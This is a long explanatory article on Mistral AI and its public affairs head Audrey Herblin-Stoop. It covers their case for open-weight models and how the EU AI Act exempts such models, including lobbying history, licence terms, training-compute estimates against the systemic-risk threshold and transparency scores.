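# Audrey Herblin-Stoop and Mistral AI's case for open-weight models under the EU AI Act

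## Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral and their argument for open weights

Audrey Herblin-Stoop is senior vice president for public affairs and communication at Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mistral publishes many of its models for anyone to download. The company argues that this makes AI easier to inspect, keeps the market open to newcomers and makes Europe less dependent on American suppliers. The argument is relevant to the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which waives some duties for openly released models.

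Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind, founded Mistral on 28 April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, told a French parliamentary hearing in May 2026 that they saw an oligopoly forming and created the company to counter it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). The company had about 1,000 employees at the time. In September 2026 it raised 3 billion euros at a valuation above 21 billion, the largest funding round any European technology company had closed, according to Baba Aissa's *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* (2026).

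Herblin-Stoop's background is in lobbying and communications. Her profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Audrey Herblin-Stoop*, starts in 2008 at MEDEF, the French employers' federation, where she was deputy director of public affairs. From 2012 she led the public affairs division of the agency TBWA\Corporate. She then spent seven years at Twitter as head of public policy for France and Russia, and moved to the betting group Betclic in January 2022.

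Herblin-Stoop joined Mistral in February 2024. Negotiators had reached the political deal on the AI Act two months earlier, on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) recounts. Mistral's arguments while the text was still being negotiated therefore came from Mensch and from Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. O co-founded the company and advised it on public affairs until the month she arrived, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

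### What it means to publish weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and modify it. Mistral's first release, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023 and has about seven billion weights.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or shares them only under a private contract, and most customers send in text and receive an answer. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers of its own hosted service to open an account, supply a valid means of payment and follow the company's usage policy. Someone who downloads a model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which Mistral has used since its first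 release, can run it on a machine with no internet connection, so that no document leaves the building. They can also retrain it on their own files, sell a product built on it, or loosen the refusals that the developer trained into it. They can keep using it if the company raises its prices, drops the model or goes bankrupt.

Users need suitable hardware to run open-weight models. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025 with 675 billion parameters, runs on a server with eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips, as Heise's *Mistral 3* reported. The smaller models released with it have 3 to 14 billion parameters and suit local machines. A bank or a ministry can therefore run the largest models itself, but few private individuals can.

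"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights". The Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), a letter to the European Commission, noted that the European Parliament had written the Act's exemption for systems whose licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share them. An outsider who has only the weights cannot fully study a model, because the weights do not show which texts it was trained on. Mistral still often calls its open-weight models open source. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, called this "open-washing" when Mistral released the weights of Mistral 3 but withheld its training data.

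Mistral AI had published its case for open models well before Herblin-Stoop arrived. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), posted with Mistral 7B, the company predicted that open models would overtake proprietary ones, as Linux had overtaken proprietary operating systems. It promised developers full control over "the engine that powers their application", including its guardrails and editorial tone, and presented open models as a safeguard against misuse because public institutions could audit them. The company also announced proprietary models for paying customers in the same post.

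### Her case at Paris City Hall

Herblin-Stoop gave her fullest statement on the subject on 3 April 2024, two months into the job, when she and Lucas Buthion of the telecoms group Iliad appeared before Paris city councillors. According to the minutes, Ville de Paris' *L'IA et le développement économique* (2024), she said Mistral had about 43 people and that the number changed every Monday.

Herblin-Stoop gave three reasons for releasing models openly. She said the internet's great successes had all relied on open source, which helps innovation by sharing knowledge. Start-ups and large companies can build applications on Mistral's models free of charge, which she hoped would produce a dense European ecosystem with its own champions. She also argued that because the technology is so revolutionary, regulators, researchers and associations should be able to examine and check how it works.

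That last reason bears most directly on AI law, and she supported it the least. Open weights let a researcher test a model as often as they like without asking its developer. But her example was developers who report what does not work, and when a councillor, Émile Meunier, asked about feedback, she added that outsiders, rather than Mistral, run the evaluations of its models for accuracy, coding and bias. A regulator could learn from all this how a model behaves, but not what went into it. Meunier had introduced himself as a fervent defender of free software. She replied that there were many semantic debates between "libre" and "open source", but did not say which standard Mistral's models met.

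In the same talk she presented proprietary models as the other half of the business. Mistral sold these through cloud providers, with Microsoft's Azure already signed up and an agreement with Amazon announced that day. It also installed models on the servers of public bodies and companies with sensitive data, where, she said, nobody else sees the data. The company's 2023 post had credited open models with the same benefit. Both kinds of model can offer it, because the protection comes from having the weights on one's own machine, which a private contract can arrange as well as a public download can. Privacy is therefore a weaker reason for giving the weights to everyone, though it is a good reason for wanting them.

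Mistral AI still combines its own service with open weights. In *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, of 6 October 2026, it offered its largest model first through that service and promised to release the weights at the end of the month.

She was milder on regulation than her chief executive. Another councillor, Emmanuel Coblence, asked why a start-up of forty people, with researchers at its core, needed a director of public affairs. She answered that lawmakers had moved earlier on AI than on previous technologies to avoid repeating the mistakes they had made with social networks, and that a purely hostile stance would be "sterile". She was worried about complexity. She covered the whole world alone, while Google, Meta and OpenAI had many people doing her job. Large companies can easily comply with complicated rules, she argued, so they have an interest in letting the rules grow complicated enough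 to shut others out. This is a serious point about small firms, but it has little to do with openness, since a start-up that published nothing could make the same argument.

### The engine and the car

Mistral's best-known argument against rules for models rests on a comparison, and Mensch and Herblin-Stoop have used it for different ends.

Mensch made his version of the argument in October 2023, when he told Sifted that a model is a tool, almost a programming language, with which people can write malware as well as useful software. In a November statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, he said, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued that governments don't regulate the programming language C even though criminals write malware in it; they ban the malware and strengthen the networks. So the law should regulate the applications that people build on models.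 Mistral argued that market pressure would keep model makers from neglecting safety under this approach. According to Best of AI's summary, if the law holds products to a safety standard, the firms that build them will demand models they can make safe, and model makers will compete to supply them.

If the comparison holds, a hospital that builds a triage tool is responsible for that tool, and Mistral need not foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Publishing weights would be no more blameworthy than publishing a compiler, the program that turns written code into something a computer can run. Open models would not need an exemption, since developers would have no duties for the model itself, whether open or closed.

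In the Paris hearing, Herblin-Stoop used her version of the analogy to describe Mistral's business. "We create the engine, but not the car," she said in French, meaning that Mistral builds models and leaves the applications to others. She later returned to the image to talk about competition, saying that three rivals controlled the whole chain, from computing power and data to models and finished software, "where we have only the engine", and that Mistral had to go partly through them to reach customers. She wanted users to be able to choose the model behind a product, and recalled the fight over Internet Explorer twenty years before. She drew no conclusion about whether the law should regulate models. If anything, her use of the image points towards more intervention against the companies that control the whole chain.

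The comparison works best as a legal argument for a specialised product. Unlike Mistral, the firm that sells a CV-sorting tool knows who uses it and the consequences of a mistake. Even there, the comparison proves less than Mensch needed, because governments also regulate engines. European law sets emission limits for tractor and excavator engines separately from the machines they go into.

Mistral's argument is weakest when people use a model directly, without an application. Sifted reported that Mistral 7B gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, a request that the main competing models refused. Mensch replied that this "was not a mistake". But the person who typed the question needed no application, so there was no product maker for the law, or the market pressure that Mistral relied on, to influence. The comparison with C also fails here, because a compiler translates what a programmer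 already knows how to write, whereas a trained model supplies knowledge that its user may lack, and its developer chose the data and the training that put it there. Best of AI also reported a compromise that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed at the time, with full duties for the developers of the largest models and lighter ones for the rest.

Mensch also wrote in 2023 that nothing in the behaviour of these models justified changing the rules, a judgement about the models available at the time. In May 2026 he told the National Assembly that Mistral's own models could find all the software vulnerabilities publicly credited to Mythos, a model that its American developer, Anthropic, had restricted because of its hacking ability. He offered this as proof that a competitor was marketing fear. His claim also suggests that a fair amount of the hacking ability lies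 in the model itself, not only in the applications built on it.

His position has hardly changed. "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," he told TIME in May 2024. Two years later, speaking of military customers, he said that choices about deployment and usage "are not our business", in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He gave the deputies a better reason for this second remark than the engine analogy: the French army has the democratic legitimacy to decide on uses, and a company does not. That reason does not apply to open weights, because an anonymous downloader has no such legitimacy.

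### Sovereignty

Mistral uses "sovereignty" to mean that European states and firms can run AI that no foreign government or supplier can switch off. The company now uses this as a selling point, advertising "open-weight models you own and control".

Mistral links openness to sovereignty most clearly in an open letter of 13 November 2025 to Emmanuel Macron, Friedrich Merz and Ursula von der Leyen, which it signed with Mozilla, Hugging Face (a platform where developers share models) and some forty other organisations. They sent it before a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, as MLex's *Mozilla, Mistral AI, others say openness should be core* (2025) reported. The letter, published by the Open Source Initiative as *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), argues that governments and firms can change supplier if they can freely use, adapt and host a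 technology. It also argues that shared building blocks save European developers from reinventing them, that open technology spreads European influence over standards, and that local communities can adapt it to their own languages. The signatories asked for procurement rules that do not favour proprietary vendors, funding, access to publicly funded computing power and public data, and help in using open-source AI. They did not ask for lighter duties under the AI Act. In February 2026 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that its consultation on technological sovereignty had taken the industry's push into account, according to MLex's *Industry's push for open-source, AI in tech sovereignty reflected in EU consultation* (2026).

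The letter defines open source as technology that is "free to use, inspect, adapt, and share". Mistral's open-weight models under Apache 2.0 meet most of that definition, but it is doubtful whether they are free to inspect.

Mensch made a different case on 12 May 2026, when he and Herblin-Stoop testified under oath before a National Assembly committee investigating France's digital dependencies. He spent a few sentences on open models, describing them as something the company had given to the world for anyone to modify and deploy, and as a way to displace established firms. Most of what he said about sovereignty concerned trade and electricity. He conceded that Europe could not do without foreign suppliers, but argued that a continent that produces and exports some of its digital services has leverage over those who sell it the rest. He expected European firms to spend the equivalent of 10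 percent of their wage bill on AI within three or four years, about a trillion euros, and said this money would leave Europe if the technology were American. (His figures were imprecise. Later in the session he estimated 10,000 euros a year for each of 400 million people and gave the total as eight trillion, when it is four trillion.) He said that essential services and armies need AI that nobody can cut them off from, and that France would become "a vassal state" if Europe had no share of the market.

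Open weights give good protection against a cut-off, since nobody can withdraw a file that a ministry already holds. That protection is the same whoever trained the model. Mistral AI itself announced in 2026 that its platform would run GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The case for needing a European developer must therefore depend on Mensch's other arguments, about trade, research and culture, which would also apply to a closed European model.

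The cultural argument also conflicts with the engine analogy. Mensch told the deputies that models have a certain politics and shape language and ethics, so a Europe without its own models would depend on choices made in the United States and China. Herblin-Stoop had made a similar point in Paris. She said that Americans credit the Wright brothers with inventing the aeroplane while the French credit Clément Ader, and that a model picks up such leanings from the languages it is trained on. If that is right, a model carries its maker's choices into every application, which makes it harder to claim that the model is a neutral component.

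Herblin-Stoop spoke only twice at the National Assembly, and never about open weights. She first pointed to the life-cycle analysis Mistral had carried out on its models with the French environment agency Ademe and the consultancy Carbone 4, which she presented as a step towards transparency and a common method. Her second answer was about EU bills on cloud computing. She argued that a "sovereign" cloud must be free of foreign control and its data out of reach of American laws such as the Cloud Act, and that a registered office in Europe is not enough. She also supported a European preference in public procurement, "admittedly imperfect", as a way to create openings for European companies. In 2024 she had told the Paris councillors that Mistral wanted customers to choose it for better models at a lower price, not because it was French.

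She has said little else about open weights on the public record. In March 2026 she spoke to AFP about copyright, as Mistral was proposing that AI developers pay a levy of 1 to 1.5 percent of their revenues to support European culture.

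## How the AI Act came to exempt open models, and which ones

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and its draft had no rules for models like Mistral's. Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, quotes Herblin-Stoop on how those rules were added. She told a panel in spring 2025 that people did not want to wait five more years for another law and said "let's try to force generative AI into this Act". She was right about the hurry, but member states had been discussing general-purpose AI since late 2021, before ChatGPT. France proposed duties for it in May 2022, while it chaired the Council of the EU.

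### The bargaining of 2023

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, when Mistral was less than seven weeks old. It wanted binding duties for developers of "foundation models", the usual term at the time for large models that others build on. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, and register their models in an EU database. Parliament's text exempted free and open-source AI components from most of the Act, but it expressly excluded foundation models from that exemption. The article on developers' duties repeated that they also applied to models released under open-source licences.

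In July 2023, before Mistral had released a model, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three smaller groups raised the first organised objection on behalf of open source. Their joint paper asked for proportionate duties for foundation models, with separate treatment for open-source development.

Mistral worked through governments. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after the company was founded. Cédric O helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, which warned that the Act would harm Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". As a minister in 2022, he had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner.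 Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he himself had said something one week and heard the state announce it the next. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications, not models, which was also Mensch's engine argument.

In October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a tiered scheme, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then stalled the talks. In a joint paper that November, they argued that the risks lay in how AI systems were applied rather than in the technology. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and write "model cards", short documents describing a model's abilities and limits, with no sanctions at first. Parliament would not accept self-regulation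 alone. The December deal kept binding rules for all general-purpose models but limited them mostly to documentation and transparency. Only developers of models above a threshold of computing power had to assess and reduce risks. The deal also partly exempted open-source models below that threshold.

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". French senators were already complaining about O's influence that December, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023). There is good evidence that the companies had access, but weaker evidence that they changed the outcome. Paris and Berlin had industrial reasons for wanting a European AI company to succeed, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were lobbying against the same duties. Still, the two governments adopted a position very close to that of their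 national start-ups when it mattered, and it seems fair to credit Mistral with a real share in weakening the rules for models in general.

Mistral's part in the open-source exemption is less clear. Mensch's engine argument applied to open and closed models alike. Parliament's June text already treated open source separately and included much of the wording on when a developer is making money from a component. The GitHub group had asked for that separate treatment to cover foundation models. Mistral did make the exemption less valuable by helping to reduce the duties for ordinary models to paperwork and copyright, which left little to waive.

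Mensch himself told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

### What the law waives

The final text sets rules for general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Article 53 gives their developers four duties. They must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They must tell firms that build on a model what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. And they must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

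Article 53(2) exempts developers from preparing technical documentation and providing information to other firms if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Article 54(6) also exempts open-source developers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative inside it, which helps a Chinese developer but not Mistral, a French company.

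The waiver does not cover models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to belong in the systemic-risk class, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, as the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner responsible, pointed out. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

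| Duty | Closed GPAI model | Open-source GPAI model | GPAI model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative (non-EU developers only) | Yes | Waived | Yes |
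| Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Recitals 102 to 104 in the AI Act's preamble give two reasons for the exemption. Open-source software helps research and economic growth, and a model whose weights, architecture and usage information are public already ensures a high level of transparency. Recital 103 excludes components that a developer sells or otherwise makes money from, though putting a model in a public repository does not count as making money from it. Recital 104 keeps the duties on training data and copyright, because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data or about respect for copyright. It also says that openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk.

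Lawmakers thus accepted much of Herblin-Stoop's argument that openness lets outsiders check a model, but rejected it for training data. They could have gone further in rejecting it. Anyone can read a model's size and structure from the published files, but the documentation that Article 53(2) waives also covers where the training data came from, how the developer selected them, and how much computing power and energy the training took, none of which is in the weights. An open-source developer therefore need not document for the AI Office how much computing power it used, even though that number decides whether it is exempt. The developer must still know the number because of its duty to notify, and the Commission can demand information from it, which an outsider with only the weights cannot do.

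### Mistral's licences

The Act does not specify which conditions a free and open-source licence can include, but the Commission did so in its July 2025 guidelines. A licence may require users to credit the developer or to redistribute the model only under comparable terms, and may include narrow safety restrictions. It does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts users above a certain scale, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

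Under the guidelines, a developer that lets academics use a model for free but charges companies for it is monetising the model and loses the exemption. A developer can sell hosting or support alongside a free model and keep the exemption, as long as nobody has to buy them to use the model.

Mistral's releases under Apache 2.0 qualify as open under the Act. They include Large 3 and the small Ministral models, which Wikipedia's article *Mistral AI* lists with their licences. Mistral also sells access to Large 3 through its own service, but the model still qualifies because anyone can download the same weights for free.

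Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, does not qualify for the exemption. Mistral's documentation says it has "open weights", but under the company's research licence. Willison noted at the time, in *Mistral Large 2*, that this licence permits only research and non-commercial use, though businesses could use the model through the paid service. Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, has a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. The modified licence withholds all rights from companies with revenue above 20 million dollars a month, which is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' objection to limits on scale.

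*Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) examines Large 4's licence, which is again a modified MIT licence and is generous in most respects. A company can run the model internally, retrain it, pass it on, or sell software that has it built in. But a company that sells hosted access to models, with customers largely controlling the input, needs a separate licence from Mistral for every commercial use. This applies regardless of revenue, to a small European hosting firm as well as to Amazon. Cornelißen adds that it is unclear whether the requirement covers products that let customers write prompts with few restrictions.

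This looks like the guidelines' example of a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The clause protects Mistral's hosting business, so it can hardly count as a safety restriction either. Large 4 is open-weight, but it almost certainly does not qualify for the open-source exemption, regardless of its training compute. Mistral could change that by removing one paragraph from the licence.

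### Which models cross the threshold

Training compute still decides whether Mistral has the heavier duties. For a language model there is a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Active parameters are the weights the model uses to process any one token. Large 4 has a trillion weights, but it sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so 49 billion are active. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six.

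Large 4 therefore needs about 294 billion operations per token and would pass the legal threshold of 10^25 operations after training on roughly 34 trillion tokens. Counting the layers that turn text into numbers and back, as Cornelißen's higher figure of 52 billion active parameters does, lowers that to 32 trillion. Large 3, with 41 billion active parameters, would pass the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens. Large 2 used all of its 123 billion weights for every token and would have passed it at under 14 trillion. Large 4, Mistral's newest model, has eight times as many weights as Large 2 but can be trained on more than twice as much text before reaching the threshold.

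Outsiders don't know the number of training tokens. A total of 34 trillion would be large but not extraordinary, since the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion for its 2024 model V3, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025.

Large 4's training compute can also be estimated from its hardware. Mistral AI says it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that training took roughly two months. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at full speed the cluster would perform about 4.9 × 10^25 operations in sixty days. Real training runs often reach 30 to 40 percent of the theoretical speed, which would put Large 4 between 1.5 and 2 × 10^25. To stay under the threshold, the run would have to have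 averaged no more than about 20 percent.

This makes it likely, but not certain, that Large 4 is above 10^25. The higher estimate implies at least 50 trillion tokens, which is a lot of text, so the chips may have run less efficiently or spent part of the two months on other work. The guidelines also count the computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights.

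It is harder to tell whether Large 3 passed 10^25 operations. Franzen says it was trained on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips. At 35 percent of their theoretical speed, these would need nearly four months to reach that total.

Mistral's legal site labels Large 3 and Medium 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5 each as a "General Purpose AI Model", without mentioning systemic risk. These are the company's own classifications, and outsiders can't easily check them. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which scores what the company has disclosed about Medium 3, gave Mistral no points for training compute, the amount of data or the hardware. It is unclear how Mistral or the AI Office classifies Large 4.

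Mistral may have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold before. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the training compute of the first Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that of Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25, and marks both estimates as low-precision. The first Large came out in February 2024, but Corporate Europe Observatory wrote the following month that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold. Crossing it is becoming common. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Unless the Commission changes the threshold, it will cover more and more open-weight models that are far from the best available.

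### Mistral's position since the law passed

The duties for GPAI models took effect on 2 August 2025. That July, Mistral had joined Airbus, ASML and other large European companies in an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*. It also signed the Code of Practice that month, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they meet the duties.

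Mistral had asked for a delay and not got one, so signing the Code was sensible. A Commission spokesman told Haeck that signatories would have a "reduced administrative burden", and Herblin-Stoop had complained of complexity in Paris the year before. The Code also follows the law's treatment of open models. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already excluded open-source models without systemic risk from the transparency commitments. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the safety chapter is for models with systemic risk. The burden of signing for Mistral therefore depends heavily on how many of its models are in that class.

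In its 2026 playbook for European AI, Mistral asked the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds" for GPAI models but did not propose a figure. The Act has contained a numerical threshold from the start, so Mistral may have wanted a different one, or clearer criteria for designating models below it. The company also wanted GPAI developers to have access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision, and wanted new rules delayed until standards and guidelines are ready.

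Lawmakers accepted that last argument for other parts of the Act. Parliament approved the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, on 16 June 2026. Its preamble, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de RÉGLEMENT DU PARLEMENT EUROPÉEN ET DU CONSEIL* (2026), says that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Council then gave its final approval, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) reported. According to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, the omnibus postpones the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as toys to August 2028. The start of the GPAI duties could not be postponed because they had already been in force for almost a year.

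The main change for GPAI developers is that the AI Office will oversee AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model (Sidley, *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations*, 2026). This new role would cover Mistral's chatbot, but not a product that a hospital supplier builds after downloading Large 3, because the supplier did not develop the model. The omnibus also extends some relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", which under the EU's definition have fewer than 750 employees. Mistral, with about 1,000 employees, was already too large to qualify.

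Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has also been able to enforce the GPAI duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That grace period covers Large 2 and Medium 3.0 but not Large 3 or Large 4, which came out too late.

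## Whether open weights have brought transparency, competition and sovereignty

The AI Act spares open models some paperwork partly because lawmakers accepted that publishing a model makes it transparent. Mistral and Herblin-Stoop also argue that open weights keep the market competitive and make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers. By December 2026, a fair amount of evidence had accumulated on all three claims.

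### Transparency

Published weights let outsiders learn a lot about how a model behaves. A researcher can test the model without asking the developer, and someone else can repeat the test on the same file years later, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change or retire it at any time. Unlike a service that only returns text, published weights also let the researcher record the activity inside the network while it answers, work out which parts matter for a given answer, and alter those parts to check.

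The weights are much less useful for finding out how the developer made the model, since they don't record the training data, how it was filtered or how much computing power the training used. A tester can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage it has memorised, which shows that the passage was in the training data, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the passage was absent.

Mistral discloses very little about how it makes its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and how the company handles the consequences. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and then settled their disagreements. Mistral scored 18, against an average of about 41. Only Midjourney and xAI scored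 lower, with 14 each.

Mistral earned none of the 34 points for resources, which cover data sources, filtering, computing power, energy and cost. In a help-page passage quoted by Stanford CRFM, Mistral says of both its open and commercial models, "We do not communicate on our training datasets". Herblin-Stoop presented Mistral's environmental life-cycle analysis to the National Assembly as a step towards transparency. The scorers checked Mistral's page about its environmental work and found no energy or carbon figures for the model they were grading. Mistral also got no points for risk evaluation, because it had published no risk tests of the model and named no outside testers.

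Three of Mistral's 18 points came from terms of service that forbid customers to test its products for vulnerabilities. The index gives points for a clear policy, even a restrictive one, so the scorers credited Mistral for making plain that it had no bug bounty, no process for reporting flaws and no legal protection for well-meaning researchers. This is a good argument for open weights, since someone who downloads a model under Apache 2.0 and runs it on their own hardware is not using Mistral's service and needs no such protection.

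Mistral's score fell 37 points from 55 in the previous edition, the largest drop of any company, according to Stanford University (2025). Part of the drop reflects changes in the method. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same, and the average score fell by 17 points. Mistral also submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that submit one tend to score considerably higher. The researchers therefore searched for public information themselves, with help from an AI agent, and sent Mistral the draft scores to correct. Anthropic did not submit a report either, but it lost only 5 points.

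The index is a poor test of open weights, though, because Mistral's score is for Medium 3, a closed model. With an open model, Mistral would have earned the point for public weights and probably two more for disclosing the model's size and architecture. Its score would then have been about 21, still the third-lowest.

Other companies' results show only a loose link between open weights and disclosure. The five developers with open flagship models averaged 50 points and the eight with closed ones about 35, but IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) account for the whole gap. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have far better-known open models, averaged 30. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it.

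Liesenfeld made the charge of "open-washing" against Large 3, whose weights are fully open. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for Mistral Large 3 lists no information on the texts used in pretraining, the main stage of training, and no datasheet describing them. Several of the entry's links lead to pages about Mistral 7B, from 2023, so it is an unreliable guide to the rest of Large 3's documentation, but Mistral's own policy confirms the point about data. Liesenfeld argued that without documented data nobody can properly evaluate the model's performance or test whether it complies with the law. He added that Mistral draws attention away from more open projects such as Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers also give access to the data. He found this jarring because Mistral had just signed a letter championing open data.

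He is right about compliance. A newspaper that opted out of data mining can't tell from the weights whether Mistral respected the opt-out, which is why the Act still requires open developers to provide a summary of their training content. His point about performance is too strong. A high score on a well-known test means little if the test was in the training data, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses such overlap, but testers can write new questions that the model hasn't seen.

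The best reply on Mistral's behalf is that most users need only the weights. A hospital that wants to know how often Large 3 misreads its discharge letters can test the model on those letters, on its own servers, and the training data would hardly help. Liesenfeld himself granted that the release helps with local data governance and fills a gap for high-performance European models. This reply works well for customers but less well for the regulators and associations Herblin-Stoop mentioned in Paris, because many of their questions, such as those about copyright and personal data, concern the training data.

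### Competition

Mistral's claim to keep the market open became harder to defend in February 2024, the month Herblin-Stoop joined. Fortune (2024) reported on the 26th that the company's new flagship model, Mistral Large, would not be open. Microsoft announced the same day that it had invested 15 million euros in Mistral and would offer its models through Azure. A Microsoft spokesperson first said that the company had not taken a stake, but it then clarified that the investment would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round, according to The Star's *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024).

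Members of the European Parliament who had spent months hearing about the needs of European start-ups were furious. According to RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*, Kim van Sparrentak, who had worked closely on the AI Act, said the story of "European champions" seemed to have been "a front for American-influenced big tech lobby". Green members asked two commissioners to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory relayed a suspicion from the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for Microsoft and Google, since people involved in the negotiations had noticed both companies lobbying less towards the end.

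Bertuzzi later found better evidence on the timing. In *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, Bertuzzi (2024) compared the period of Mistral's lobbying with a statement by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the investment talks had taken "some months of work". Microsoft made its announcement only eleven weeks after the December deal on the Act. Unless Smith was speaking very loosely, Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while telling governments that strict rules would hand the market to American firms.

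The overlap doesn't show that Microsoft directed the lobbying. Mistral had been talking to the Commission since the summer of 2023 and had its own reasons to want lighter rules. It was also already worth billions, so Microsoft's 15 million euros bought only a small stake. American companies benefited from the lighter duties for ordinary models, whether or not anyone intended that. They did not get everything France, Germany and Italy had proposed, because Parliament insisted on binding duties for the most powerful models. Brando Benifei, who oversaw the drafting for Parliament, called Mistral's lobbying "legitimate but strong" and said the deal with Microsoft showed that Parliament had been right not to give way on systemic risk.

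Mistral declined to comment at the time, but the French digital minister, Marina Ferrari, defended it in parliament a week later. She said that the company had combined open and commercial models from the start and that selling through many channels would reduce concentration (Assemblée nationale, *Intelligence artificielle*). The first point is true, since Mistral had announced proprietary models in the same post as Mistral 7B. On concentration, the British competition authority decided in May 2024 not to investigate Mistral's partnership with Microsoft (Gemmell, 2024, *Microsoft partnership with France's Mistral AI won't face British antitrust probe*).

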